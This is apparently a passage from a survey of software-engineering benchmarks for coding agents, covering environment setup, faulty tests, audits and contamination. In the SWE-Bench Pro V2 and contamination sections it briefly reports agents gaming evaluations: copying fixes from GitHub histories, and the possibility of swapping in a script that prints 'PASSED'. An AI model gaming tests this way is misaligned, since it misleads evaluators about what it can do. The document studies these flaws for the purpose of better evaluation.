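The newer RepoLaunch has an extra agent that reduces the setup agent's long list of commands to a short rebuild command, finds the shortest useful test command, and writes the log parser. Li and colleagues tested the whole process on 152 tasks in eight languages and compared it with SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding harness given the same job in a single instruction.

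With GPT-5, RepoLaunch built 120 of the 152 projects (79%) and produced a complete adapter, with the correct fail-to-pass tests, for 98 (64%). SWE-agent built 95 and produced complete adapters for 48. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch built 138 projects and produced complete adapters for 127, while SWE-agent built 124 and produced complete adapters for 80. The better model cut the gap in building projects from 25 to 14, but RepoLaunch kept a large lead in producing complete adapters, perhaps because it has separate agents for the later steps.

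With GPT-5 and a tool for editing files, RepoLaunch built 129 projects instead of 120. Li and colleagues normally turn the editing tool off, because an agent trying to make all the tests pass might fix the bug that the task is about.

Setting up one task with RepoLaunch costs about $1.70 in model fees on average, ranging from $1.23 for Java to $2.68 for C and C++. Python costs less, about $0.65, partly because a standard parser can read most Python test results. Li and colleagues compare this with published figures for two other Python pipelines. SWE-rebench costs about $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20–30% of the time, while OpenSWE costs $19.10 and succeeds about half the time. These rates come from different repositories, so the comparison is rough. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.80 per working Python setup for RepoLaunch and $0.30 to $0.50 for SWE-rebench. If there are many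 candidates, a cheap tool that often fails can be the better choice, but the projects it sets up will be the easy ones.

Model fees are only part of the cost. For SWE-rebench V2, the setup agents processed 21,692 repositories for about $1,900 in model fees. Validation then required 583,809 container builds, which took about 26,400 hours of computing, and the finished images take up 26 tebibytes.

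Other groups now study setup as a separate problem, and *HerAgent* (2026), which presents a harness for environment setup, lists at least half a dozen benchmarks for it. Their success rates are hard to compare because the benchmarks define success differently. *EnvPilot* (2026) criticizes EnvBench for accepting a setup if the installation ends without an error and an automatic code check finds nothing wrong, since the project's tests may still not run. It also criticizes the evaluation of the tool ExecutionAgent for not using a fixed commit, which means the task changes whenever the project does. *EnvPilot*'s own benchmark has 112 tasks in nine languages, each tied to one commit, and an agent must run at least one of the project's test suites.

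*EnvAgent* (2026) reports success on 67–91% of 54 scientific repositories, depending on the language model, compared with 37–52% for two other methods. Success means the container can be built and run, with further checks on whether the software works properly. This standard is easier to meet than RepoLaunch's standard of a complete adapter, so the 91% does not show that EnvAgent is the better tool. EnvAgent also used more tokens than the two methods it was compared with.

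### Which projects are left out

Automatic setup has let benchmarks draw on far more repositories than SWE-bench's 12, but the projects are still a selected group. To build SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues began with 8,577 Python repositories, each starred (bookmarked) by more than 1,000 GitHub users. They kept the 2,609 that met their requirements for activity and an open-source license, and the first release contained tasks from only 93 of them. Three of those 93 repositories (a package manager, a checker for cloud configuration files and the plotting library Matplotlib) supplied almost a quarter of the release's 1,319 tasks.

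Some projects drop out because their builds exceed the available time or memory. Li and colleagues stopped any command that ran for more than 30 minutes. Running out of time or memory caused 61% of the failed C and C++ builds, and Li and colleagues believe more time and better machines would fix most of these. Other projects need something that a single container cannot easily provide. About 10% of the failed C# builds required a database or another container, and some JavaScript and Go projects needed a key for an online service. SWE-rebench V2 covers only software that fits in one container, which excludes many systems made of several cooperating programs.

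The setup tool also affects which languages appear in a dataset. In Wang and colleagues' SWE-Bench++ pipeline, about 40% of candidates in Python, Go and JavaScript led to a working environment with readable test results, compared with around 10% in C, C++ and C#. Yet RepoLaunch built 92% of its C# candidates, its highest rate for any language. The two pipelines started from different projects and counted success differently, but a gap that large suggests that SWE-Bench++ handled C# poorly, rather than that C# is especially hard to set up. Averaging scores over all the tasks in such a dataset gives more weight to the languages that its setup tool handled well.

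This selection probably makes agents look better than they would on ordinary software. A project that installs cleanly and has thorough tests gives an agent a quick way to check its own work. Li and colleagues found that even in the prepared environments of SWE-bench-Live, agents failed to reproduce bugs or check their fixes mainly because they did not know how to run the project. Agents would presumably have more trouble with a program that takes an hour to compile or needs three other programs running.

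## Faulty tests, and the alternatives of repairing or hand-writing tasks

A fail-to-pass test that accepts the developers' fix may still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones. Developers write tests to confirm the change they made, but benchmarks use those tests to grade solutions the developers never considered. In 2026, OpenAI audited two benchmarks built this way and stopped recommending both. Other groups have since tried to repair the faulty tasks or write better ones from scratch.

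### Too strict, unstated or too weak

Some tests reject correct solutions that differ from the developers' own. The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the types programmers have declared for their variables. The developers' fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, although the name appears nowhere in the issue. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run.

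*SWE-rebench* gives a possible reason why SWE-bench's filter for such tasks missed some. For certain projects, SWE-bench ran the tests with detailed error messages turned off, which can hide a failed import.

Other tests check requirements that the agent never received. In sympy-18199, a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent must fix a function that solves equations of the form x^n = a mod p. The function omits the solution zero when a is a multiple of p. The issue describes only this omission, but the developers' pull request also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that its models often fixed the omission correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. Adding those issues to the task description would make the task fair. The pylint task is harder to repair, because a fair description would have to reveal part of the developers' design.

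A test suite can also cover too little, so that incomplete or wrong solutions pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only error cases, so a cache that never saves or returns anything passes.

Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen the tests in two steps. The first adds tests for parts of the changed code that the original tests never run. In the second, a language model writes plausible but wrong patches, and tests are added to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had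 passed the original tests, or about 20%.

Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because stronger tests can be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team inspected its first set of new tests and found tests in 53 of the 500 tasks that depended on particular behavior of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests before counting the rejections.

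### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. In February, OpenAI reported material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 tasks and checked unstated requirements in 26, while the remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

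The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, a sample that a model often failed. Unfair tests cause failures, so they are likely to be more common in this sample than in the full set of 500 tasks. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, but this audit cannot show by how much. The audit was also unlikely to find many tests that cover too little, since agents tend to pass those.

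Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests and unstated requirements in all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models the issue and the tests, but not the reference patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no. On 206 tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be fair or unfair, this method flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 published submissions had solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. This is consistent with OpenAI's sample being heavily weighted towards faulty tasks.

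Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment. They had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks while keeping the requirements that the issue supported. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% now passed. Any loosening lets more patches pass, so they also required the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed.

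If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Some of these patches are probably wrong, though, because a loosened test can accept too much. One pylint test now accepts any absolute file path that contains the program's name. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the experiment is not a fully independent check. Even so, the size of the gain suggests that unfair tests had been rejecting many correct patches.

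In the opposite direction, SWE-ABS rejected patches amounting to about 73 tasks per submission. A resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be too high or too low by dozens of tasks, and the two errors may not cancel out for a given model.

Unfair tests should also limit how high an honest score can go, yet *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026. A system with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of the unstated details, worked them out from the surrounding code, or remembered them from training.

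### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from 2025, as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The changes are larger than in SWE-bench and often affect several files. To try to prevent problems like the one in pylint-4551, its builders gave each task a description written by a person, a list of requirements, and a section with the names and inputs of new functions. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

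OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as possibly broken after reading the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI gives a summary figure of about 30%.

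Unlike the 59.4% figure, this is an estimate for a whole public benchmark. It may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers chose tests that covered too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. An agent may find it harder to notice that tests miss part of a feature than that they reject a working patch.

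Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, more than in SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-Bench Pro's instructions are more detailed. Tests for a larger change can depend on more details, and the person writing the requirements has to notice them all. OpenAI traced the problem to how the tasks originate. Developers and users often settle what a change should do through long discussions, so the original issue, the merged code and the tests may not match. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models.

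### Do automatically collected tasks have the same faults?

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live take their tests from the same kind of pull requests, so newer tasks are not necessarily fairer. People have little time to check each task, but simple rules can catch some faults. SWE-rebench's limit of one linked issue per pull request would have excluded sympy-18199. SWE-rebench also requires that, for the tasks it uses to score models, the tests run without import errors before the fix, which would have excluded pylint-4551.

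Such rules cannot detect every arbitrary requirement. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task, django-16667, in which a date form crashes if someone enters a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired form to return the text "0-0-0", but the issue does not specify a return value. Returning the user's original entry, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would also stop the crash but would fail the test. No import error or extra issue reveals this problem, so a person or a model has to compare the issue with the test.

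The Nebius team tried to automate this comparison for SWE-rebench. They trained a language model on the ratings developers gave when OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified. The model receives the issue, the reference patch and the test patch, and predicts whether the tests are fair, whether the issue is clear and whether the task would take more than an hour. The table shows its results on 413 examples held out from training.

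| Label | Accuracy | Accuracy from always choosing the commoner answer | Share of problem cases found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness of the tests | 67% | 56% | 42% of faulty tests |
| Clarity of the issue | 79% | 80% | 20% of unclear issues |
| Complexity of the task | 81% | 76% | 71% of tasks over an hour |

The 79% is slightly lower than the score a program would have got by calling every issue clear, since 329 of the 413 issues were clear. The test label carries some information but misses more than half of the faulty tests. The Nebius team released the labels so that users could filter the dataset, and acknowledged that some tasks would remain unsolvable from the issue alone. They used only one of the three labels, complexity, when choosing tasks for their own benchmark.

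For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues compared several prompts for finding unclear issues with a language model. With the prompt they chose, 83% of the issues the model flagged were in fact unclear, but it found only 10% of all the unclear issues. They also had a model label each task with possible problems, such as names that the tests require but the issue omits. To check these labels, they compared labeled tasks with apparently clean ones of similar size and language. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of the clean tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 8% of the labeled ones. A model's score on a set of new tasks can therefore depend heavily on how many faulty tasks remain in the set.

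Automatic checking has improved since then. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of newer models found 89% of the unfair tests in their validation set, but that set left out borderline cases, so the figure is not directly comparable with 42%. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a system that reuses lessons from earlier labeling and outperformed older methods at judging both issues and tests in eight programming languages. A live benchmark could run checks like these every month at modest cost.

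Tests taken from pull requests can also be good. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of tests in three benchmarks, including whether they avoided checks tied to one implementation. At the same threshold, 93% of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks passed, compared with 63% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, although both sets come from real pull requests. The difference suggests that test quality depends heavily on which changes the builders choose and how carefully they check them.

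### Repairing the tasks: SWE-Bench Pro V2

The case for repairing a benchmark is that most of the work is already done. The projects run, real developers wanted the changes, and reviewers can concentrate on the faults. Dan and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They repaired 391, discarded 89 and kept 642. In the last audit round, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

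Their main rule was that the instructions must state any behavior that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference patch achieves it. One task, from the security scanner Vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. If the scanner cannot read an application's name, the hidden test requires "Sample", but several agents reasonably reported "Sample.app", the name of the folder. The repaired instructions state that the ".app" ending should be removed. All five systems that Dan and colleagues report for this task then solved it, though no system had before.

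A second engineer tested each of these repairs by solving the task from the new instructions, without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The repair was kept only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a more direct check than asking reviewers whether a task seems fair. It shows that a competent programmer can succeed without inside knowledge, though not that every correct solution would pass.

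The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but more than half of them had problems in the grading program or the container. For example, if an agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also changed, the old grader sometimes could not apply the tests and marked the agent as having failed. Unstated requirements, contradictions between the instructions and the tests, and insufficient tests account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark. That is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review, so the 66% figure does not mean that OpenAI missed half of the faulty tests.

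Dan and colleagues also changed how agents are graded. In an earlier round of their work, a model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes remained once GitHub was blocked. The new setup cuts off the internet except for the connection to the model. It also grades each patch in a fresh container, because in the old one an agent could have replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and received full marks without fixing anything.

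On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 resolves all but four of the tasks (99.4%). This leaves almost no room for better models to show improvement, but Dan and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still useful. It shows that many of the remaining failures on the old version were not due to a lack of ability. It also separates cheaper and weaker systems, which score as low as 87.2%, and allows fair comparisons of cost and speed because every task is known to be solvable. A company can also use it to check whether a new version of its agent is worse than the last.

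These are good reasons to keep it, but they don't make it a good test of the strongest models. Dan and colleagues selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these do not separate the top four systems. The fixes were also public before the tested models were released, so an agent without internet access to look them up could still remember them.

Repair makes the tasks less like ordinary maintenance, too. Many of the new instructions specify an exact value, message or order that a user reporting a bug would rarely mention. The engineers also wrote almost no new tests, so they discarded 33 tasks whose existing tests were insufficient.

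### Writing new tasks and graders

If developers write a task especially for a benchmark, its solution need not be public. They can also design the grader to accept different solutions, instead of reusing tests meant for one patch. DeepSWE does both, with 113 original tasks in 91 repositories and hand-written programs that check whether the requested behavior works. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describe DeepSWE as the closest relative of their own benchmark. In the SWEPatchTest audit, 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks met the quality threshold, the highest share of the three benchmarks examined.

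On an updated version of DeepSWE, four leading models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%. They still have room to improve, but the benchmark does not separate them. They may all be failing the same difficult tasks, or they may have different strengths that lead to similar scores.

ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 tasks written by 17 engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Each engineer worked with a codebase they knew well and was not allowed to use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Toptal keeps 76 of the tasks secret, and the other 24 are public.

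The graders award partial credit. Each requirement has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Some requirements are blockers, which limit the score if the agent misses them, and some tasks also have gates, which reduce it to zero. If $c_i$ is the agent's score on requirement $i$, $w_i$ is that requirement's weight and $\kappa$ is the limit set by the blockers, the score for a run is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if the gates pass but a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

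An agent that meets requirements worth 0.9 but misses a blocker with a limit of 0.6 scores 0.6. If it has also altered the project's own tests, and the task has a gate against this, it scores 0.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, a gap small enough to be chance. The lowest of the seven models scores 32.2%. These scores include credit for unfinished work, so they are not resolved rates. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. The builders chose the final tasks because current models found them hard, so the low scores partly reflect that choice.

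Hand-written graders can also be unfair. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, warn that tasks written by experts often contain hidden assumptions and fragile grading that human reviewers miss. Vrdoljak and colleagues guard against this by testing some graders on patches whose correct result they already know. The patches include a different valid solution that the grader must accept for 35 tasks, and an attempt to cheat that it must reject for 30. Sixty-five tasks have no alternative solution to show that the grader isn't too strict. A senior engineer reviewed every task, but an independent audit of the graders is only planned.

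### FrontierCode and unstated expectations

FrontierCode sets a higher standard by requiring work that a project's maintainers would accept, and passing the tests is often not enough to meet it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and recorded whether they would request changes because of faulty behavior, damage to other code or poor code quality.

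More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), working on projects they maintain. The previous version's grading, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, combined hidden tests with the maintainers' own criteria for behavior, style and project conventions. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, kept most of this approach but made the requirements stricter. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the original.

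Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 45.5%, and Kimi K3 scores 17.7%. On the previous version they scored 54.6% and 44.2%, so the new requirements widened the gap between them from 10.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

Some of those requirements are deliberately unstated. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, FrontierCode requires the agent to fix both. OpenAI's first audit counted tests for unstated functionality as a fault, but its second audit was closer to FrontierCode's position and objected only to requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer. A good engineer would look for the same bug in similar code, but could not guess that an invalid date should become "0-0-0". Many cases are less clear and require judgment, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* acknowledges that such grading is subjective. A low score on FrontierCode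 could therefore mean that an agent is careless or that its idea of a complete fix differs from the maintainer's.

### Cost, realism and secrecy

Hand-written tasks still usually involve public code. Using code that has never been public is a stricter way to keep answers out of training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private codebases licensed from other businesses, with tasks based on problems those businesses' engineers work on. In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax, and the repair must follow different rules for different customers. The best of the eight systems tested, Fable 5.1, resolves 38.8% of the tasks.

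But Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each system eight times per task, which makes the results on those tasks more precise but gives little evidence of how the system would do on others. Each task is worth ten percentage points, more than the 7.6-point gap between first and third place.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the tasks | What a model may have seen in training | Best score |
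|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | Real changes, with repaired instructions or graders | The code and the developers' fix | 99.4% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Original changes to real projects | The code, but no merged fix | 72.3% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | Changes proposed by engineers who know the code | The code, and eventually the 24 public tasks | 67.3%, with partial credit |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | Work on projects by their own maintainers | The code and often a related fix | 45.5%, with weighted criteria |
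| Real-SWE | 10 | Problems from private companies | Neither the code nor the solution | 38.8% |

The scores in the last column use different scales and come from different models, but the newly written and private tasks still leave much more room for improvement than the repaired ones.

They also take far longer to produce. At 40 hours per task, a hundred FrontierCode tasks would take 4,000 hours, roughly ten times as long as the engineers' final review of SWE-Bench Pro. A live benchmark that added 50 such tasks a month would need about a dozen maintainers working full time. Of these methods, only automatic collection requires little enough labor to supply large numbers of new tasks every month, so live benchmarks will probably have to accept some faulty tasks or rely on automatic checks to remove them.

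Tasks written by experts are not necessarily realistic. Specific Labs argues that tasks invented by experts, however well designed, are not the ones companies need done. A real pull request is at least evidence that someone wanted the change. However, ExpertCrowd-SWE's short requests are probably closer to what engineers give a coding agent than SWE-Bench Pro's long lists of requirements are.

### Secret tasks and published audits

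Keeping a benchmark's tasks private protects it from memorization but makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders found many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the tasks. With a private benchmark, they have to trust its builders, who may have a commercial interest in the results.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Companies use these scores to decide which tools to buy, and he imagines an engineering director who reorganizes a team because a model scored 70%, without knowing that some of the successes may come from memory or that some tasks were graded on requirements the agent never received. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which hidden details the tests require, what the builders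 did to prevent leaks, and roughly how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record should give both scores.

He would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE but did not explain what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

Publishing a list of hidden requirements would give away part of the answer to a secret task. A benchmark's builders can avoid this by publishing their methods, the overall results of their audits and a sample of complete tasks, while giving an independent reviewer access to the rest. ExpertCrowd-SWE already publishes a sample of 24 tasks, though readers have to assume that these are typical of the 76 secret ones.

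Secrecy does not justify withholding audits of tasks that are already public. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the overall findings of its 2026 audits but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers cannot check those verdicts or recalculate scores with the faulty tasks excluded. Task-level records can be useful to other researchers. The Nebius team trained its quality classifier on the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 screening, and Aggarwal and Hu used the same ratings to measure how often their judges were right.

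## Contamination and the limits of using only recent tasks

A task with a clear description and fair tests can still give a misleading score if the model already knows the answer. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed before the test to a task or to information that gives away its solution. The main defense in live benchmarks is date filtering, or scoring a model only on tasks newer than its training data. This blocks some of the ways an answer can reach an agent, but not all.

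### Four routes to a known answer

Contamination is most direct when the training data contains the solution. GitHub shows an issue, the pull request that fixed it and the changed lines on linked public pages. A benchmark's dataset collects them in one record with the hidden tests. A model trained on either source may write the fix without working out what was wrong.

Later code and documentation can reveal the fix too. Any copy of Django made soon after the username fix contains `\Z`, so a model can learn the corrected line without seeing the bug report. Training data contains many such copies because developers of code models want up-to-date code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that ends in September 2023, and found the fixed code for 78.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench came out later that year, when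 most of the answers were already available for training.

A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. Zhou and colleagues searched the training set of StarCoder, an open code model, for duplicates of SWE-bench Verified's own data and found them for 10.6% of the benchmark, according to a summary in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025).

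Familiarity with a project also helps a model, even if its training data didn't include a particular fix. For example, a model trained on many copies of Django's code can identify where the login code is and what its classes are called. This doesn't count as contamination because it doesn't reveal the solution, and anyone who uses the agent on Django benefits from it. But a score that depends on this familiarity overstates how well the agent would do on a company's private code.

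Finally, an agent may look up the published fix. Because this happens during the test, it is not contamination either, but it makes the score just as misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

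### What models recall when asked

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests use a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added the parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django did add it in version 4.1, but the model could have learned this from Django's release notes, which describe the parameter, without having seen the task.

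To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answer in its questions, another judge checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the ones OpenAI published.

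All three models recalled some solutions or task text, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Given only the ID of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both changes from `$` to `\Z`, with the correct line numbers. Its version of the bug report was less exact, because it proposed the pattern the developers eventually chose, whereas the real report had suggested starting the pattern with `\A`.

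Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in a task from the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix deleted. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because the question GPT-5 asked it had already described the change, and the deleted lines were in Astropy before the fix, where any agent attempting the task can read them.

A model that remembers the key line of a fix can still get the fix wrong. GPT-5.2 received part of the title of a Django issue about logins and wrote the exact condition the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. But it put the condition too early in the function, before the code that checks whether the username was passed under another name. Its patch would reject valid logins on a site that identifies people by email address.

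OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks on which it found strong evidence of contamination. It ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found that cases of contamination were rarer and less serious, and that no model reproduced a complete reference patch word for word. This was one reason it recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. It later withdrew the recommendation because of the benchmark's faulty tests.

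*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage by splitting each issue into pieces, from vague to specific, and revealing them to a model one round at a time. After each round, human experts checked whether the model had produced any detail of the real fix that the prompt had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure appears to include cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which it might do from general knowledge of the project.

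### Why recall is not the same as inflation

An accurate memory of an arbitrary detail, such as a line number, shows that a model has seen the task or its solution. It does not show how much higher the model's score is as a result. Suppose a model has seen a share $c$ of the tasks and solves a share $s_1$ of those, but would have solved a share $s_0$ of them without having seen them. Its score is then too high by

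$$c\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

A model that has seen 65% of a benchmark's tasks and solves 80% of those scores 6.5 points too high overall if it would have solved 70% of them without having seen them, but only 1.3 points too high if it would have solved 78%. A memory probe gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks the model has seen. Directly measuring how many of those it would have solved anyway would require training the same model again without them.

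Some evaluators instead compare an agent's patch with the developers' patch, but similarity is hard to interpret. *PatchBench* (2026) describes an agent that, on a benchmark of security fixes, added the same check as the developers in the same place but worded the error messages differently and changed a loop. An ordinary text comparison would understate how alike the two patches are. The username fix, by contrast, changes only one symbol on each of two lines, so an agent that has never seen the developers' patch may still write an identical one.

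Low similarity between a model's patch and the reference patch is only modest evidence against contamination, because a model could remember the idea of a fix and write it in its own way. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that successful patches for its refactoring tasks (reorganizing code without changing what it does) differed too much from the reference patches to be word-for-word copies, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination.

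Anthropic uses a similar comparison to screen its own scores. For Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of *System Card* (2026), a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorized. If the probability for any model's patch passed a threshold, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the card's capabilities chapter, the new model's improvement on SWE-bench held up however strict the threshold was. This is good evidence that memorized patches don't explain the new model's lead over the older ones. It is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are free of memorization, since patches the screening missed may have raised every model's score.

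### Attempts to measure the effect

Prathifkumar and colleagues tested whether models know more about SWE-bench Verified than they should be able to infer. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. For comparison, they ran the same test on 500 issues from five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset and on 159 newer tasks from SWE-rebench. They then repeated the test with a list of the project's file names added. The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded.

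| Tasks | Named every changed file from the issue alone | Named at least one from the issue alone | Named at least one with the file list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.2% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| BeetleBox | 12.0% | 44.6% | 59.8% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19.3% | 38.5% | 81.7% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the results for naming every file, which suggest a roughly fivefold advantage over BeetleBox. Part of that advantage probably arises because BeetleBox fixes change more files, since the model often named one correct file there but missed others. The advantage is smaller for naming at least one file. When the model is given the file list, it scores almost the same on the January tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, which implies that much of what it had learned was file names.

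The model could have learned that from the benchmark's tasks, as Prathifkumar and colleagues suspect, or from reading a great deal of Django. They argue that familiarity should also have helped with BeetleBox, since its projects are popular too, but training data may not cover all popular projects equally. *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's o3 identified the faulty files from the issue alone with 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, while models scored below 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Neither result estimates how much benchmark scores are inflated, because an agent in an ordinary test can list the files itself.

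Wu and colleagues estimate the inflation by removing the tasks a model has probably seen. They begin by checking whether the project was in its training data. They find unusual words that recur in the project's code, give the model the code leading up to one of them, and count how often it supplies the word. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability $P_0$ each time, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

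$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With $P_0 = 0.1$, for example, six or more successes in 20 attempts would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. The actual method gives extra weight to rare and unpredictable words. It then checks whether the fixed code was still in the project at the model's training cutoff and, if so, counts the task as contaminated. On open models with known training data, this method found about 98% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged around 10% of the clean ones.

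Wu and colleagues applied the method to the ten leading systems on the SWE-bench Verified ranking as of October 2025. Depending on the model, 149 or 174 of the 500 tasks remained. The systems' resolved rates on these tasks were 4 to 8 percentage points lower than on the full set. The top system resolved 78.8% of the full set and 74.7% of the remaining tasks.

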